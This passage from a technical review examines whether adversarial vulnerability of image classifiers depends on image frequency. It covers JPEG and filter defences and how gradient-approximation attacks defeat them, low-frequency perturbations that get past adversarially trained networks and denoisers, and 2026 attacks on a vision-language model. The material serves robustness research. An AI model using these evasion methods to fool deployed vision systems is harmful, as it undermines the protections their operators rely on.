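Networks are vulnerable partly because they use fine image detail, but experiments have contradicted the suggestion in Wang and colleagues' account that this is the only reason. Removing that detail did not protect networks, and attacks made only of coarse patterns succeeded. In this section, frequency means image frequency.

### Filtering and compressing the image

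JPEG compression is the best-known defence of this kind. It splits an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, writes each block as a sum of cosine waves, and rounds the strength of each wave, usually more coarsely for fine waves than for broad ones. This rounds many weak, fine patterns to zero and might remove a small adversarial perturbation along with them.

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested this on OverFeat, an ImageNet network that classified 58% of unaltered images correctly. They altered the images with FGSM and then compressed them.

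| FGSM change per pixel value | Accuracy before compression | Accuracy after compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 steps | 11% | 26% |
| 10 steps | 9% | 17% |

Compression undid most of the damage from the smallest adversarial perturbation but little from the largest. When Dziugaite and colleagues shuffled the changes that compression had made and added them back in the wrong places, accuracy on images from the one-step attack fell to 7%, so the benefit did not come merely from disturbing the image.

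It's less clear that the benefit came from removing fine detail. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reports that the steepest drop in attack success came from compression at quality 100, which removes very little in the frequency domain. Stronger compression helped further up to a point, then made results worse, perhaps because the compression artefacts themselves caused errors. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that heavy compression lowers accuracy on ordinary images, while light compression often leaves too much of the perturbation in place.

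Later defences tried to improve on plain JPEG. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that JPEG2000 worked better than JPEG against FGSM and an iterated version of it. *Shield* (2018) describes a defence that picks a random compression quality for each block of the image and retrains the network on compressed images. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) compares five transformations, including JPEG, and reports that the best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks when the attacker knew the network but not the defence. These defences relied partly on rounding, which has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow.

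*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed how to get around this obstacle. The attacker compresses the image as usual when computing the network's output, but treats compression as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This works because a compressed image is close to the original. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker also averages over them. These methods broke all five transformations and reduced the accuracy of the strongest to 0%, with a root-mean-square change of about 13 brightness steps. *GraCIAS* (2020) later tested JPEG alone with a limit of 16/255 and found an accuracy of 9.8% for one ImageNet network and 0% for three others.

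For an exact low-pass filter, a successful adaptive attack also proves that the network is vulnerable at low frequencies. If $F$ is the filter and $f$ the network, the defended system computes $f(Fx)$. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the image changes this to

$$f(Fx+F\delta),$$

so only the low-frequency part of the perturbation reaches the network. JPEG doesn't provide the same proof, because it preserves fine patterns that are strong enough to survive rounding.

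Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, placed an exact filter in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Keeping only the lowest quarter of the frequency components raised its accuracy under PGD from 43.1% to 46.1% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 76.7% to 74.2%. Fine detail therefore contributed little to the success of PGD against this network. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, removing the highest-frequency 23% of components raised accuracy from 39.8% to 61.1%. Such a large gain from light filtering suggests that the attack was computed without accounting for the filter.

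### Attacks made of coarse patterns

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) tested the second prediction in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* by building perturbations from coarse cosine waves alone. The table shows how well the Carlini–Wagner attack worked against an undefended ImageNet network when restricted to some of the waves.

| Waves allowed in each direction | Values the attacker can set | Success rate | Root-mean-square change |
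|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 steps of 255 |
| Lowest eighth | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 steps |
| Lowest sixteenth | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 steps |
| Lowest thirty-second | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 steps |

The lowest eighth of the frequency range contains only waves with fewer than 14 cycles across the picture in either direction, each cycle more than 16 pixels long. An attacker limited to these waves fooled the network every time, with a change of about two brightness steps.

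The sizes of the changes roughly indicate the network's sensitivity to coarse patterns. If its score were linear near the image, the squared length of the smallest successful change would be inversely proportional to the gradient's energy in the allowed waves. The squared length rose by a factor of 2.5 in the second row, so the coarse waves would hold about 40% of the gradient's energy, although they make up only 1.6% of the components. The other 60% would lie in finer waves, so the network is sensitive to these too.

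Coarse patterns also help an attacker who can't see inside the network. The boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label, starts from an image that the network mislabels and moves towards the original in random steps, keeping the label wrong. When Guo and colleagues used coarse patterns for these steps, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128. Ordinary pixel noise has 1.6% of its energy in the lowest eighth of the waves. If the 40% estimate is right, a random coarse pattern shifts the score about five times as far as pixel noise of the same length.

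The coarse version also worked against two defences, JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of brightness levels. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either in 30,000 queries. The coarse version reduced the average change to about eight brightness steps, without using information about which defence was in place.

A smaller space is easier to search, but that can't fully explain these results. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared perturbations limited to the same number of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequency components, and the low-frequency perturbations worked best.

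The attacks targeted an undefended ImageNet network, an adversarially trained one, and the adversarially trained network combined with the preprocessing steps of the top four defences from a 2017 NeurIPS competition. Ordinary perturbations succeeded much more often against the undefended network than against the adversarially trained one, but low-frequency perturbations succeeded about equally often against both. The winning entry's preprocessing step, a trained denoiser, gave no additional protection against low-frequency perturbations.

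Limiting the attack to low frequencies gave no advantage against undefended networks, and in direct attacks it did worse than an unrestricted perturbation. Ordinary networks are therefore vulnerable at both low and higher frequencies, and these defences had mainly reduced the vulnerability at higher ones. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether robustness to low-frequency patterns is harder to learn or whether the training perturbations contained too few of them. Maiya and colleagues later found that networks trained against a single frequency resist attacks at that frequency, which favours the second explanation.

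The advantage of coarse patterns did not extend to CIFAR-10. Direct attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded 54.6% of the time using all 32 × 32 frequency components, 37.0% using the lowest 8 × 8 and 26.5% using the lowest 4 × 4.

Sharma and colleagues also caution that their low-frequency perturbations are visible. At the competition's limit of 16/255, people can see the patterns made from 128 × 128 components or fewer, although they can still recognise the object in the picture. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) criticises both sets of experiments for limiting the perturbation in pixel values, because people easily notice coarse patterns even when the norm is small. Guo and colleagues describe the perturbations in their direct attacks as imperceptible, which is plausible because they changed pixels by only two or three steps on average. The competition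 results therefore concern visible perturbations, but undefended networks are also vulnerable to coarse patterns that change the pixels less.

### Two tests from 2026

*Same Answer, Different Representations*, from February 2026, extends the test to Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures, using 400 multiple-choice questions. PGD limited the perturbation to 8/255 and, at each step, removed the part outside the chosen frequency band.

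| PGD perturbation | Attack success rate | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low frequencies only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High frequencies only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The success rates for low and high frequencies differ by only 13 questions out of 400, which could easily be chance. The attack enforced the pixel limit after filtering, which slightly blurs the comparison because cutting off the peaks of a wave adds back some content at other frequencies. But the spectra of the finished perturbations show that the bands stayed distinct.

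Two further tests on the same model also suggest that vulnerability is not confined to high frequencies. Removing either the low-frequency or the high-frequency part of an image gradually reduced the chosen answer's lead until the answer changed. Random noise changed about half the answers, whether it was low-frequency, high-frequency or both. That share is surprisingly high, given that rotating the images changed only 12% of answers in the main experiments. The similarity between the bands is therefore more informative than the share itself.

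Experiments by Shao and colleagues (May 2026) address a related claim, that networks become robust by relying less on fine detail. They trained eleven networks of the same design on 50 ImageNet classes. In seven of them, training also made the last hidden layer more similar to brain scans. The other four were controls that used random signals, brain responses to the wrong pictures, or no brain data.

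PGD perturbations against the more robust networks had a smaller share of their energy in the finest patterns, as one would expect if reliance on fine detail caused vulnerability. But they also had a smaller share between 7 and 14 cycles per image (a rank correlation of −0.67 with robustness), which is harder to explain that way because these patterns are fairly coarse. Other attacks and perturbation sizes gave very similar spectral profiles.

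Steering new networks towards particular frequencies did not reproduce the benefit of the brain data. The bands below 3.5 cycles and from 28 to 56 cycles had both gained share as robustness rose. Favouring both bands brought the new networks' frequency profile closer to that of the brain-guided networks, but made them less robust than ordinary networks. Most of the steered networks' internal representations were also no more similar to the brain's than those of ordinary networks.

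Other researchers had reported better robustness after building a fixed low-pass filter into a network. Shao and colleagues point out that such a filter also changes the gradients used by direct attacks. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a weaker attack, as with the compression defences.

### Why measurements of perturbations disagree

Studies disagree on whether adversarial perturbations are mainly low-frequency or mainly high-frequency. Both findings can be true of the same perturbation if the studies measure its energy differently. Suppose a photograph's energy falls as $1/r^2$ with distance $r$ from zero frequency, and a perturbation's energy falls as $1/r$. The table compares the perturbation at distances 1 and 16.

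| How the energy is measured | Value at 16 relative to value at 1 | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Per Fourier coefficient | 1/16 | Mainly low-frequency |
| Added up over all coefficients at that distance | About 1 | Evenly spread |
| Relative to the photograph's energy | 16 | Mainly high-frequency |

Huang and colleagues looked at the absolute size of each Fourier coefficient and concluded that adversarial and clean images differ mainly at low frequencies. But their perturbations targeted an adversarially trained network. Yin and colleagues had also found that PGD perturbations for such networks are mostly low-frequency, while those for ordinary networks are spread evenly across frequencies. The conclusion therefore doesn't apply to adversarial examples in general.

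Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, used a relative measure on ordinary networks. They divided images into eight frequency bands with wavelet filters and calculated the cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial versions in each band, taking a low similarity to mean a large perturbation. The average similarity was 0.9996 in the lowest-frequency band and 0.647 in the band where it was smallest.

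If the perturbation is unrelated to the image's content, these figures mean it had about 0.08% of the image's energy in the first band and 139% in the second. A perturbation with equal energy in both bands would give the same figures if the image had about 1,700 times as much energy in the first band as in the second. That is plausible, because the first band is the lowest and includes the overall brightness. A low similarity can therefore result from a weak image signal as easily as from a strong perturbation.

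Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about where the perturbations lie. Their abstract places them in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands, while their conclusion places them in the lower-frequency parts of high-frequency bands. The order of the bands probably caused the confusion. Each band's label lists three filtering steps, with "a" for low-pass and "d" for high-pass. Because every step discards half the values, aliasing after a high-pass step turns the highest frequencies into the lowest ones. If the labels follow the usual left-to-right convention, "daa", the band with the smallest similarity, is the highest of the eight. Zhang and colleagues treat it as part of the low-frequency half.

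With the bands in order of actual frequency, the average similarities are

$$0.9996,\;0.971,\;0.939,\;0.899,\;0.851,\;0.770,\;0.692,\;0.647.$$

They fall at every step, which strongly supports this reading. The pattern is then ordinary for a relative measure, because the perturbation stands out more as the photograph's own energy fades.

The band where adversarial examples stand out is not necessarily the easiest to attack. When Zhang and colleagues confined their attack to one band at a time, it succeeded 95.5% of the time in the lowest band and 63.7% in "daa". However, they divided each band in two rather than four, which suggests that their filters ran in only one direction. If so, the lowest band may have included fine detail in the other direction.

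Researchers also draw the line between "low" and "high" in different places. Guo and colleagues' best setting allowed waves of up to about 14 cycles across the image. Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency perturbations, with 128 × 128 components, could contain waves of up to about 64 cycles, a range that includes all of the 28-to-56-cycle band Shao and colleagues call middle frequencies. A CIFAR-10 image can hold at most 16 cycles in either direction, so almost everything in it would be low-frequency by Guo and colleagues' standard. This complicates comparisons between datasets, which also have real differences that led Maiya and colleagues to conclude that the vulnerable frequencies depend on the data.

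The spectrum of a perturbation also depends on the attack and its norm. Under an L-infinity limit, FGSM changes each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, which can create fine patterns that the gradient lacks. If the gradient is a single coarse wave along the rows of an image, its sign is a square wave, with about 81% of its energy at the original frequency and the rest at higher odd multiples of it. A single step of an L2 attack follows the gradient itself and adds none of these finer waves. In practice the difference may be small, since Shao and colleagues found similar profiles under both norms. Attacks that search with random pixel noise have a stronger bias towards fine patterns, because most of the directions they try are high-frequency.
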